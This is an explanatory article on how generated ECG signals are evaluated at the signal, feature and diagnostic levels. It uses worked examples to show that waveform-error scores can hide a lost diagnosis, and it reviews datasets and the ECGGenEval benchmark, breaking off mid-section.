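# Evaluating AI-generated ECG: signal, feature and diagnostic checks

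## What an ECG shows and how generated ECGs are made

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph of the voltages that the beating heart produces on the skin. The Dutch physician Willem Einthoven introduced the method at the start of the twentieth century. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) call it the most common diagnostic procedure for the heart in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*. A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to record twelve traces, usually ten seconds long, while a smartwatch records only one trace. Many people wear only an optical pulse sensor, which does not record an ECG.

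Generative models, which are neural networks that output signals instead of labels, can fill in the missing traces or create new ones. A generated ECG is any ECG trace that comes from such a model rather than from electrodes. Its quality depends on the specific features a doctor would look for in it.

### Waves, intervals and four diagnoses

Heart muscle cells discharge (depolarize) just before they contract and recharge (repolarize) afterwards, so each heartbeat leaves the same series of marks on the ECG. The P wave is a small bump produced when the atria, the two upper chambers, discharge. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike produced when the ventricles, the large pumping chambers, discharge. Its upward peak is the R wave, and the dip after it is the S wave. The broad T wave appears as the ventricles recharge. Between the QRS complex and the T wave is the ST segment, which normally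 runs flat along the baseline.

Doctors also measure the time between these marks. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds, according to Cleveland Clinic's *ECG Parameters*. The QRS complex should last less than 120 milliseconds. The QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, should stay below 420 milliseconds, or perhaps 440 in women. The time from one R wave to the next gives the heart rate.

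Different diagnoses depend on different parts of this pattern. Here are four, one for each property that a generated ECG has to get right:

- **Rhythm.** In atrial fibrillation the atria fire so fast that no distinct P waves appear, and the QRS complexes come at irregular times. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, treats that combination as the hallmark of the condition. A model that adds neat P waves to such a trace has removed the diagnosis.
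- **Conduction.** In first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block the signal takes too long to pass from atria to ventricles, and the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds. On standard ECG paper, the difference between 190 and 210 milliseconds is half a small square.
- **ST level.** When a blocked coronary artery starves part of the heart wall, the ST segment can rise above the baseline. A common threshold is 0.1 millivolts, or one millimeter on paper.
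- **Voltage.** A thickened left ventricle (left ventricular hypertrophy) produces larger spikes. One criterion in StatPearls adds the R wave in chest lead V5 or V6 to the S wave in V1 or V2 and asks whether the sum exceeds 35 millimeters, which is 3.5 millivolts. This one needs true heights, and it needs them in the chest leads.

### Twelve leads, of which four are arithmetic

A lead is a pair of electrodes, or one electrode measured against a combination of others, and the trace they produce. Einthoven's model represents the heart's electrical activity at any instant as a single arrow, the heart vector, and the voltage in a lead as the projection of that arrow onto the lead's axis. A wave of depolarization moves the trace up when it travels toward the positive electrode and down when it travels away. A wave travelling at right angles to the lead's axis barely moves it. The twelve leads therefore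 record the same electrical activity from different directions.

Later physicists refined this picture, as Kligfield and colleagues explain. A lead has a strength as well as a direction, and both depend on the shape of the torso and how well its tissues conduct, so the same heart would produce different traces in a different chest. This is one reason no universal formula can derive all twelve leads from a few.

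For some of the leads, though, a universal formula does exist. The six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) all come from three electrodes, on the right arm (RA), left arm (LA) and left leg (LL). Lead I is the voltage LA − RA and lead II is LL − RA. Lead III is LL − LA, which is just the second minus the first. Each of the other three compares one electrode with the average of the other two: aVR, for instance, is RA − (LA + LL)/2. Writing everything in terms of I and II gives

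$$III = II - I, \qquad aVR = -\frac{I + II}{2}, \qquad aVL = I - \frac{II}{2}, \qquad aVF = II - \frac{I}{2}.$$

The other four limb leads can be calculated exactly from leads I and II, because the three electrodes have only two independent voltage differences between them. If lead I reads 0.6 millivolts and lead II reads 1.0 at the same instant, then III is 0.4, aVR is −0.8, aVL is 0.1 and aVF is 0.7, whether the patient is sick or healthy.

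The six chest leads, V1 to V6, each add a new measurement, the potential at one spot on the chest relative to the average of the three limb electrodes. *NEF-NET+* (2025), which presents a model for generating ECG views, likens these leads to cameras at different positions. Doctors use V1 to V4 mainly to examine the front wall of the heart and V5 and V6 for its side wall.

Some chest leads are easier to reconstruct than others. *Deep learning model for ECG reconstruction reveals the information content* (2025) measured how much information the leads share by how well a network reconstructed them. V6 was close to the limb leads, while V3 carried information that they lack. The review by Obianom, Ng and Li (2025), *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG*, describes a factor analysis in which three leads, with a conversion fitted to the individual patient, accounted for about 99 percent of the information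 in all twelve. This overlap makes it plausible to reconstruct a 12-lead ECG from a few leads. But models fitted to one patient usually outperform generic ones, and a new smartwatch owner gets a generic model.

The exact relations can also inflate scores. In *BiMa-ECGSR*, Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi (2026) gave a neural network leads I, II, V1 and V4 and had it predict the other eight. Their comparison method computed the four limb leads by the formulas above and estimated the four chest leads with a simple linear filter. Over all eight leads, the simple method scored higher, with a median correlation of 0.999 against 0.995. On the chest leads alone, the network scored higher, with 0.979 against 0.962. Half the simple method's values in the first comparison were perfect by construction, so its 0.999 mostly reflects the formulas. When a study starts from leads I and II, the chest-lead score is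 the more useful one.

### Reconstruction, translation and synthesis

Generated ECGs come about in three ways, and these differ in what there is to compare the output with.

Reconstruction means estimating missing leads from measured ones. The researcher takes a real twelve-lead recording, hides some leads from the model and keeps them as the reference. The hidden leads come from the same patient and the same ten seconds as the input, so it makes sense to compare the model's estimates with them point by point.

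Translation means producing an ECG from another kind of signal, usually the photoplethysmogram (PPG), an optical recording of the blood pulse at the finger or wrist. If someone recorded a real ECG at the same time, the generated ECG has a real counterpart here too. But the pulse is a mechanical consequence of the heartbeat and may not determine the electrical details. In *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*, a review of 256 studies, Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026) therefore call for comparing the generated ECG with the target ECG, and also with the source signal to find features that nothing in the source supports.

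Synthesis generates a new ECG from random noise and a condition, such as a diagnosis or a text report. The new ECG doesn't come from a real patient, so there is no true trace to compare it with. Evaluators can only check whether it fits the condition and whether a large batch of outputs resembles a large batch of real ECGs. A near-perfect match with one real ECG would be a bad sign, because the model may have memorized that ECG from its training data.

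Bao and colleagues call the first restoration, which for them also includes removing noise, and the second cross-modal generation. Their fourth role, augmentation, is the use of generated signals as extra training data for a classifier.

Most generated ECGs come from three families of model. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short internal code and decodes that code into the output. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated signals from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a signal.

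The model families tend to have different weaknesses. When several outputs would fit the same input, an autoencoder may produce the typical one and lose a rare abnormality. A GAN's discriminator may give a high score to a trace that looks real but has incorrect intervals. Diffusion models don't require training two networks against each other, but they need more computing time because they work in many steps.

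### Three levels of checking

A signal-level check compares waveforms directly, usually by mean square error (MSE, the average squared difference between two traces) and the Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC, which measures similarity of shape and ignores offset and overall scale). In synthesis, a generated ECG has no matching real ECG, so the check compares whole distributions of signals instead. A feature-level check compares clinical measurements such as heart rate, PR interval or R-wave height. A diagnostic-level check tests whether a classifier or a clinician reaches the right diagnosis from the generated ECG, or the same diagnosis as from the real one. *Multi-channel masked autoencoder and comprehensive evaluations for reconstructing 12-lead ECG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the three levels in a benchmark named ECGGenEval.

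### Scores for a diagnosis

Diagnostic-level checks borrow their scores from the evaluation of classifiers. A real case shows how they work. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, tested a network on 827 ECGs that cardiologists had labeled. For first-degree AV block, the published scores imply these counts:

| | Cardiologists: block | Cardiologists: no block |
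|---|---|---|
| **Network: block** | 26 true positives | 4 false positives |
| **Network: no block** | 2 false negatives | 795 true negatives |

Precision is the share of the network's alarms that were right: 26 of 30, or 0.867. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that it found: 26 of 28, or 0.929. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{52}{58} = 0.897,$$

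where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 leaves out the 795 true negatives, and for good reason. A network that never reported a block would be right on 799 of the 827 ECGs, which is 96.6 percent, and would be useless.

These measures depend on the alarm threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ECG with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ECG without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For rare diagnoses, a classifier with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, so Ribeiro and colleagues preferred to plot precision against recall.

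A macro average gives the score for each diagnosis equal weight. The network's six F1 scores average about 0.93, and atrial fibrillation, with 13 patients, counts as much in that figure as fast heart rate, with 36. Misreading one of those 13 patients changes the recall for atrial fibrillation by almost eight percentage points, so small differences between macro averages may not be meaningful.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers after removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

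$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reader kept the same rate of each answer but the two answered independently. In the table, the network and the cardiologists agree on 99.27 percent of ECGs. Chance alone would give 93.23 percent agreement because both label nearly every ECG "no block", so kappa is 0.89.

The cardiologists sometimes disagreed too. Agreement between the first two readers of these ECGs, measured by kappa, was 0.964 for left bundle branch block (delayed electrical conduction to the left ventricle) but only 0.741 for first-degree AV block. A third specialist resolved the disagreements. Most of the network's errors involved measurements near a sharp cutoff, and a very small distortion in a generated ECG can move such a measurement across the cutoff.

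### The recurring datasets

Models that generate ECGs are usually trained on PTB-XL. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes the original release of 21,837 ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs from 18,885 patients. A German research institute had held the recordings since the 1990s. The current version has 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients. The labels come from a set of 71 statements, and the diagnostic statements fall into five groups. *ECG-image-database*, a collection of ECG images built partly on PTB-XL, gives the current number of ECGs in each group: normal (9,514), infarction (5,469), ST or T-wave change (5,235), conduction disturbance (4,898) and hypertrophy (2,649). One ECG can belong to several groups.

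PTB-XL is divided into ten fixed parts, and most studies train on the first eight, tune on the ninth and test on the tenth. Some conditions are very rare in the dataset. The original release has 16 ECGs with complete AV block and 17 with posterior infarction, so a test part holds one or two of each, and researchers can't conclude much about such conditions from PTB-XL alone.

CPSC2018, a dataset from a Chinese signal-processing challenge, contains 6,877 twelve-lead ECGs, each 6 to 60 seconds long. Chen and colleagues used it to test how a model trained on PTB-XL performed on recordings from a different source.

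CODE-test is the set of 827 ECGs behind the table above, each from a different patient of a telehealth network in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. It covers six diagnoses: first-degree AV block, right bundle branch block, left bundle branch block, atrial fibrillation, and slow and fast heart rates in which the beat starts in the normal place. It does not cover infarction or hypertrophy, so a generated ECG can do very well on CODE-test even if its ST level and voltage are wrong. A successor, *CODE-II*, has 66 diagnostic classes and its own test set.

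MIMIC-IV-ECG is by far the largest of the four, with roughly 800,000 ten-second ECGs from about 160,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Many come with a short text report from the recording machine, so the collection is useful for models that turn text into ECGs. It also links to the hospital's other records. For example, *ECG for laboratory values* (Palanchuk, 2026) matched ECGs to blood tests from the parent database, MIMIC-IV, and trained a network to estimate a marker of heart failure.

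## Why a low error can hide a lost diagnosis

Studies that can compare a generated ECG with a real one usually compare the waveforms first. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) scores reconstructed leads by correlation, the share of variance explained and two kinds of average error. *BeatFlow-ECG* (2026), which translates pulse recordings from wearables into ECG, reports average error, correlation and the timing of the heartbeats. Average error and correlation come from general signal processing and weight every sample equally. In an ECG, however, a tenth of a second in the ST segment can determine whether a patient needs emergency treatment, while the flat stretch between beats matters very little to that decision.

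### Four measures of waveform error

Let $x_n$ be sample number $n$ of the real trace, $\hat{x}_n$ the same sample of the generated trace and $N$ the number of samples. A bar marks an average over the trace. The four usual measures are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (x_n - \hat{x}_n)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{PRD} = 100\,\sqrt{\frac{\sum_n (x_n - \hat{x}_n)^2}{\sum_n x_n^2}},$$

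$$\text{PCC} = \frac{\sum_n (x_n - \bar{x})(\hat{x}_n - \bar{\hat{x}})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (x_n - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (\hat{x}_n - \bar{\hat{x}})^2}}.$$

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error, so its unit is millivolts rather than square millivolts. The percentage root-mean-square difference (PRD) expresses the same error as a percentage of the real signal's size. The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) ranges from −1 to 1.

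If a generated trace matches the real one except that it sits 0.07 mV too high throughout, the mean squared error (MSE) is about 0.005 mV², but the Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) remains 1. A cardiologist can still read ST elevation correctly, because it is a height above the baseline of the same trace.

PRD can also mislead because its denominator depends on where zero lies. Some databases add a constant to every sample for storage (1,024 units in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database), and failing to remove it makes the PRD misleadingly low. *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Evaluation of ECG Signal Quality* (Němcová, Smíšek and colleagues, 2018) reviewed about 40 measures for compressed ECGs. It recommends subtracting the mean of the real signal in the denominator and notes that many authors do not say which version of PRD they used.

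### One heartbeat, two errors

An artificial heartbeat makes the weakness of these measures easy to calculate. It lasts 800 ms, which corresponds to 75 beats a minute, and it has three parts on a baseline of 0 mV:

- a triangular R wave, 1 mV high and 80 ms wide at the base
- an ST elevation of 0.2 mV that lasts 100 ms
- a triangular T wave, 0.3 mV high and 160 ms wide at the base

Flat gaps of 40 ms separate the parts to keep the arithmetic simple, although in a real ECG the ST segment joins the QRS complex directly. The ST elevation is twice the common threshold of 0.1 mV, so a beat like this could come from a patient with a blocked coronary artery.

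Suppose one model reproduces the beat perfectly except that it deletes the ST elevation. Another model reproduces the whole beat but 20 ms late, which is half a small square on ECG paper. If every beat is late by the same 20 ms, the heart rate, intervals and wave heights are all correct and no diagnosis changes.

For a triangle of height $h$ and base $b$, the samples add up to $hb/2$ and their squares to $h^2b/3$. Moving the triangle by $s$ milliseconds, up to half its base, gives a total squared error of $h^2 b\,(u^2 - u^3/2)$ with $u = 2s/b$. Moving the rectangular ST elevation leaves an error of 0.2 mV for 20 ms at each end. The totals over the beat are:

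| Part | Sum (mV·ms) | Sum of squares (mV²·ms) | Squared error after a 20 ms shift (mV²·ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R wave | 40 | 26.67 | 15.00 |
| ST elevation | 20 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| T wave | 24 | 4.80 | 0.79 |
| Whole beat | 84 | 35.47 | 17.39 |

Deleting the ST elevation gives an MSE of 4.00/800 = 0.005 mV². The shift gives an MSE of 17.39/800 = 0.0217 mV², more than four times as high.

The correlation needs means and variances. The real beat has a mean of 84/800 = 0.105 mV and a variance of 35.47/800 − 0.105² = 0.0333. Without the ST elevation the mean is 0.080 and the variance 0.0329, and the covariance of the two traces is 31.47/800 − 0.105 × 0.080 = 0.0309. Hence

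$$\text{PCC}_{\text{deleted}} = \frac{0.0309}{\sqrt{0.0333 \times 0.0329}} \approx 0.93.$$

The shifted beat has the same mean and variance as the real one, so the covariance is the variance minus half the MSE:

$$\text{PCC}_{\text{shifted}} = \frac{0.0333 - 0.0109}{0.0333} \approx 0.67.$$

By both measures the dangerous error scores much better than the harmless one. The same holds for PRD. Three more distortions help to put the figures in proportion:

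| Generated beat | MSE (mV²) | RMSE (mV) | PRD | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST elevation deleted | 0.0050 | 0.071 | 34% | 0.93 |
| Whole beat 20 ms late | 0.0217 | 0.147 | 70% | 0.67 |
| Whole beat 40 ms late | 0.0574 | 0.240 | 114% | 0.14 |
| Every voltage halved | 0.0111 | 0.105 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Flat line at 0 mV | 0.0443 | 0.211 | 100% | undefined |

A beat that is perfect except for arriving 40 ms late has a higher MSE than a flat line. Most of the error comes from the R wave, which is so steep and narrow that a small shift lines up its peak with the baseline. The error then counts twice, once where the wave should be and once where it is.

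Tang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Electrocardiogram Time-Series*, found the same thing with real recordings. When they shifted an ECG in time without changing its shape, the MSE rose from 0.281 to 1.579. They also tested how well models forecast the next second of an ECG. On three of six datasets, Medformer had a lower MSE than their own model, PSSM, but did worse on a measure they had designed to ignore small shifts. On one of the three, Medformer's MSE was 0.904 and PSSM's was 0.956, but on the new measure, where lower is also better, Medformer scored 1.629 and PSSM scored 0.182.

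That measure, the feature-based Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of features that a trained network extracts from real and generated ECGs. It fixes the problem with shifts, but it compares one whole set of ECGs with another, so swapping the generated ECGs of two patients would not change the result. It therefore can't replace checking that each patient's diagnosis has been preserved.

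How much the shift matters depends on the task. In reconstruction, the measured leads show when each beat happens, so large timing errors should be uncommon. In translation from a pulse sensor, the pulse reaches the finger after the heart's electrical signal and the delay varies, so a good ECG can easily come out slightly early or late. Either task can also produce an ECG that is missing ST elevation.

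### Correlation ignores voltage

Halving every voltage leaves the PCC at exactly 1. If $\hat{x}_n = a x_n$ for any positive $a$, the covariance is $a$ times the variance of $x$ and the standard deviation of $\hat{x}$ is $a$ times that of $x$, so $a$ cancels.

Halving the voltages in an ECG can change the diagnosis. A patient with an R wave of 2.4 mV in V5 and an S wave 1.6 mV deep in V1 has a sum of 4.0 mV, or 40 mm on paper, which meets the 35 mm criterion for a thickened left ventricle. In the halved ECG, the sum is 20 mm and no longer meets the criterion. The ST elevation in the artificial beat would also drop from 0.2 mV to 0.1 mV, which is the threshold.

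The halving does increase MSE, so it makes sense to report an error in millivolts alongside a correlation. This works only if the traces are still in millivolts. Many researchers rescale each ECG before training, and after that neither measure reflects the patient's true voltage.

### What an average leaves out

Researchers usually calculate a published score by averaging the error over time, then over leads, then over patients. Each step reduces how much a short or rare finding affects the score.

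Suppose that a model deletes every ST elevation but is otherwise flawless. In an affected lead, the MSE is 0.005 mV², as above. If the elevation appears in three of the twelve leads, the average for that patient is 0.00125 mV². If one patient in twenty has such an elevation, the average for the test set is 0.0000625 mV², an RMSE of about 0.008 mV. This is less than a tenth of the diagnostic threshold, even though the model misses every one of these patients. Averaging over time hides rhythm errors in the same way, because a single abnormal beat makes up only about 8 percent of a ten-second ECG at 75 beats a minute.

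Rare diagnoses have little effect on a model's mean error. Bao and colleagues point out that only 73 of the 21,799 ECGs in PTB-XL are labeled atrial flutter, a fast and regular atrial rhythm. If a model's error on those 73 were ten times its error on the others, the overall mean would rise by 3 percent.

The median error can hide a lost diagnosis even more easily than the mean. *Deep learning model for ECG reconstruction reveals the information content* reports both mean and median MSE, because a few extreme cases pull the mean up. Some of those cases are recording artifacts, but others are rare diseases, which barely affect the median. The study also found lower errors on healthy ECGs than on diseased ones. Only 52 of the 268 people in its test set were healthy, so the same network would probably have a lower average error on a test set of mostly healthy people.

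Scores also rise when researchers count leads that the model received as input or that can be calculated exactly from it. If a network receives lead I, returns it unchanged and reaches a correlation of 0.80 on each of the other eleven leads, the twelve-lead average is 0.82. With leads I and II as input, all six limb leads are exact, and 0.80 on the chest leads becomes an average of 0.90. Scoring only the missing signal avoids this. The lead-reconstruction study above scores only the missing chest leads, and *ImputeECG* (2026), which fills gaps in incomplete recordings, calculates its errors only over those gaps.

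### A dataset validated by RMSE

An older dataset paper shows how several of these problems can affect a single number. In *Design and technical validation to generate a synthetic 12-lead electrocardiogram dataset* (2023), Yoo, Moon and colleagues produced 6,000 ECGs to stand in for hospital records that privacy rules keep closed, with 1,000 for normal rhythm and 1,000 for each of five abnormal findings. They call the dataset synthetic, but their method is a kind of reconstruction, since a network generated each lead from three real leads of the same recording. As evidence of accuracy, they reported an average RMSE of 0.042 µV and a cosine similarity of 0.993.

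The unit, µV, is almost certainly a mistake. An R wave is often around 1,000 µV high, so an error of 0.042 µV would be about one part in 24,000 of its height. All signals had been scaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.042 is a fraction of the signal's range. In a lead that spans 2 mV, that is 0.084 mV, not far below the threshold for ST elevation.

The cosine similarity is also less impressive than it looks, because it resembles PCC but does not subtract the means. In a lead with a downward S wave, scaling to the range from 0 to 1 lifts the baseline above zero, so any two traces share a large constant part. If the artificial heartbeat sits on a baseline of 0.3 mV instead of 0, its cosine similarity is 0.91 with a flat line and 0.99 with the version that lacks the ST elevation.

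The choice of inputs also helped keep the error low. For lead III, for example, the network received leads II, aVL and aVF, and in millivolts lead III is exactly ⅔ × (aVF − aVL). All six limb leads can be calculated in a similar way from the inputs that Yoo and colleagues chose. Errors were lower for the two groups of limb leads, at 0.030 and 0.034, than for the chest leads, at 0.053. By diagnosis, normal ECGs had the lowest error, about 0.034. Prolonged QT interval had the highest, 0.052, according to the lead-by-lead figures, though the paper's text lists first-degree AV block as the highest.

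Besides reporting RMSE, Yoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the generated ECGs and tested them on real ones, with an average accuracy of 93.4 percent. The tests covered five findings: slow heart rate, atrial fibrillation, first-degree AV block, prolonged QT interval and left axis deviation (a shift in the main direction of the heart's electrical activity). None of these depends on ST level or on the height of the waves in the chest leads. Yoo and colleagues also warn that the generated amplitudes differ from the real ones, which makes the dataset hard to use for clinical research on ECG peaks, a limit that can't be seen from the RMSE of 0.042.

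### Why training on MSE flattens the differences between patients

MSE is a common training objective as well as a score, and this affects what the generated ECGs look like. Let $X$ be the measured leads and $Y$ a quantity that the model has to estimate, such as the voltage at the R peak in V5. Write $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$ for the conditional mean, the average of $Y$ over all patients whose measured leads look like $X$. For any estimate $f(X)$,

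$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big] + E\big[(m(X) - f(X))^2\big].$$

The cross term, $2E[(Y - m(X))(m(X) - f(X))]$, is zero because, for a given $X$, the second factor is fixed and the first averages to zero. No model can change the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only if $f(X) = m(X)$. The model with the lowest possible MSE therefore gives every patient the average of all similar patients.

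Averages vary less than individuals. The variance of $Y$ splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(m(X)) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big],$$

where the last term is the variation that the measured leads do not explain. The model's estimates have the variance of $Y$ minus that unexplained part. If $R^2 = \mathrm{Var}(m(X))/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the share explained, the estimates have only $R^2$ times the true variance.

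The errors then follow a pattern. Let $e = m(X) - Y$ be the error. Since $m(X)$ is uncorrelated with the unexplained remainder $Y - m(X)$, the covariance of $m(X)$ and $Y$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(m(X))$. This gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e, Y) = \mathrm{Var}(m(X)) - \mathrm{Var}(Y) = -(1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e) = (1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

and so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(e, Y)^2 = \frac{(1 - R^2)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)^2}{(1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y)} = 1 - R^2.$$

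The covariance between the error and the true value is negative, which means the model tends to estimate high values too low and low values too high. This regression to the mean is still strong when a model looks good. If estimates and true values correlate at 0.9 across patients, $R^2$ is 0.81 and the correlation between error and true value is −0.44.

Diagnoses often depend on unusual values. Suppose the sum of the R and S waves in the hypertrophy criterion averages 2.5 mV across patients, and the model explains 64 percent of its variance. If the relation is linear, patients with a true sum of 3.8 mV get an average estimate of 2.5 + 0.64 × 1.3 = 3.33 mV, which is below the 3.5 mV limit that their true value exceeds. A developer could stretch all estimates away from the mean until their spread matches that of the true values, but their correlation with the true values would still be only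 0.8, and the MSE would go up.

The $R^2$ in this derivation describes how one quantity varies between patients. It differs from the $R^2$ or PCC that studies calculate along a trace, where most of the variation is the rise and fall that all heartbeats share. A model that generated the artificial beat without ST elevation for every patient would reach a PCC of 0.93 on a patient who has the elevation, but would explain none of the variation in ST level between patients.

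Uncertain timing produces a different kind of flattening. Suppose the measured signal leaves two equally likely positions for a triangular R wave, 40 ms apart. The conditional mean is the average of the two triangles, which is a flat-topped wave 0.5 mV high and 120 ms wide. No patient has that beat, and its width is at the upper limit for a normal QRS complex. Yet its expected squared error is 10 mV²·ms, compared with 20 mV²·ms for a model that draws a proper R wave at one of the two positions at random, as a diffusion model might.

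The result holds exactly only for an ideal model with unlimited data, and a real network can deviate from it in either direction. Researchers have, however, used a hospital's ECG algorithm to measure regression to the mean in reconstructed leads. The network in the lead-reconstruction study, which was trained on MSE, also had trouble reproducing the height of R waves. The study attributes this to a low sampling rate and the small weight of narrow peaks in MSE. The artificial beat supports the second explanation, because an R peak that is 0.1 mV too low adds only 0.27 mV²·ms to the squared error, compared with 1.0 for an equal error along the ST segment. MSE penalizes an R wave much more for being in the wrong place than for having the wrong height.

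### An early remedy from ECG compression

Engineers who compress ECGs faced this problem long before generative models. They needed to know how much detail they could discard to store long recordings in less space. PRD was their standard measure, but Němcová and colleagues explain that it was a poor one, because an algorithm with a PRD of 5 percent might distort the ST segment while another with a PRD of 10 percent might remove mostly noise.

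Zigel, Cohen and Katz (2000), in *The weighted diagnostic distortion (WDD) measure for ECG signal compression*, proposed comparing clinical features instead of samples. A program first finds the waves in the original and the reconstructed ECG. It then measures features such as P-wave duration, QT interval, T-wave shape and ST elevation, 18 in all by Němcová and colleagues' account. The normalized differences form a list, $\Delta\beta$, and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds a weight for each feature:

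$$\text{WDD} = 100 \cdot \Delta\beta^{T}\,\frac{\Lambda}{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}\,\Delta\beta,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the weights. In words, it is a weighted average of squared feature errors.

A simplified version with four equally weighted features (heart rate, R height, ST level and T height) is enough to reverse the ranking of the two changes to the artificial heartbeat. Deleting the ST elevation causes a 100 percent error in one of the four features, so the distortion is 25. The 20 ms shift changes none of them, so its distortion is 0.

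Zigel and colleagues tested the full WDD measure by running four compression algorithms and asking three cardiologists to judge the results, in part without seeing the original. WDD correlated with the cardiologists' opinion better than PRD did. *Analysis by synthesis ECG signal compression* also used WDD during compression to choose how to encode each beat.

WDD did not solve this problem, because it depends on a program that finds the start and end of each wave, and such programs make mistakes, especially on unusual ECGs. Someone also has to choose the weights. According to Němcová and colleagues, a non-cardiologist set them for the original study, though they should reflect clinical importance.

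Later measures avoided the search for waves by splitting the signal into frequency bands and weighting the error in each band. *Diagnostic Quality Assessment for Low-Dimensional ECG Representations* (Kovács, Böck and colleagues, 2022) shows that these measures can report a large error even when nothing of diagnostic value has changed. In its example, a slow baseline drift was perfectly removed from an ECG, leaving the diagnostic content intact. PRD was 20.4 percent and two band-weighted measures were 31.2 and 26.0 percent, which would put the cleaned ECG in the quality groups "not bad" and "bad". The paper proposes returning to human readers, who classify simple wave shapes in both versions, and measuring the agreement with Cohen's kappa.

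Some current studies report each feature error separately, without weights. *LVCG* (2026), a model that reconstructs leads through a three-dimensional picture of the heart's activity, lists errors for R-peak timing and for the QRS, QT and PR intervals in milliseconds, and for ST level in millivolts. In one setting, its R peaks were off by 374 ms on average, compared with 783 ms for another model. An error of 374 ms is almost half a heartbeat and probably means that beats were missing or wrongly matched, which a reader could not have inferred from an MSE.

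### What signal-level checks do well

MSE and PCC are quick to compute, need no labels or wave-finding program, and catch gross failures. When Tang and colleagues tested models that generate an ECG from recorded heart sounds, all but one produced nearly flat lines. Those outputs had an MSE between 0.92 and 1.01, against 0.65 for the model that found the R waves, so MSE was enough to tell the usable output from the useless ones.

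Signal measures are also well suited to restoration tasks with a true reference, such as when a model must remove known noise that researchers added to a clean ECG. The clean trace gives the correct value at every sample, and both traces have the same timing. Bao and colleagues accept signal measures as evidence that a corrupted recording has moved closer to its reference, but they also want checks on wave shapes and events, because a smoother trace may have lost an abnormality.

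Better waveform scores often come with more accurate features. In *LVCG*, the feature errors largely followed the same trend as MSE, although its QT error was slightly worse than the other model's in one setting. Němcová and colleagues compared their measures with the judgment of two experts and kept MSE in their recommended combination of eight.

A low enough error can rule out the loss of a particular diagnostic feature if the error is measured on a single trace. Lowering the ST segment by 0.1 mV for 100 ms adds at least 1 mV²·ms to the squared error, or 0.00125 mV² when averaged over an 800 ms beat. If the MSE for one beat in one lead is below that limit, the model cannot have lowered the whole segment by that much. A test-set evaluation can report the share of beats, assessed separately in each lead, that fall below the limit, with a separate figure for patients with ST elevation.

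## ECGGenEval: one reconstruction model tested at three levels

Most earlier studies of lead reconstruction reported how closely the waveforms matched and little else. In December 2024, Chen and colleagues published a reconstruction model together with ECGGenEval, a benchmark that adds checks on heart rate and diagnosis. They scored the same model at all three levels, so their tables show how well a waveform score predicts the other two, and in several places it predicts them badly. *ECGTwin* (2025), which presents a model for generating ECGs from text, uses three similar levels.

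### How MCMA turns one lead into twelve

The model is a multi-channel masked autoencoder (MCMA). It takes any one of the twelve leads and outputs all twelve. Most earlier networks accepted only one particular lead, so covering every possible input would have required twelve networks.

The input to MCMA is a grid with one row for each lead. The measured lead goes into its own row, and the other eleven rows contain zeros. If $e_i$ is the measured trace of lead $i$, $E$ the complete real ECG and $f$ the network, then the input and the training objective are

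$$X^{(i)} = (0, \dots, 0,\, e_i,\, 0, \dots, 0), \qquad L = \big\lVert E - f(X^{(i)}) \big\rVert^2.$$

All twelve leads are available during training, and zeros mask eleven of them. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error over the whole ECG. The first half of the network shortens the signal step by step while extracting features, and the second half expands it again. Shortcuts between the halves preserve fine detail.

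The position of the filled row identifies the measured lead. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues copied the measured lead into all twelve rows instead, and the average PCC on PTB-XL fell from 0.777 to 0.720. They also trained a network on lead I alone. Given lead I, that network had an MSE of 0.0176, against 0.0177 for MCMA, so MCMA lost very little accuracy by accepting any lead.

MCMA processes 1,024 samples at a time, which at 500 samples per second is about two seconds, or two or three heartbeats. A ten-second ECG becomes five pieces, with a little padding at the end. Chen and colleagues did not filter or rescale the signals, so errors in voltage still count.

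### The three levels

At the signal level, ECGGenEval uses MSE and PCC as defined in the previous section. Each combination of an input lead $i$ and an output lead $j$ has its own score, and the overall figure is the mean of all 144:

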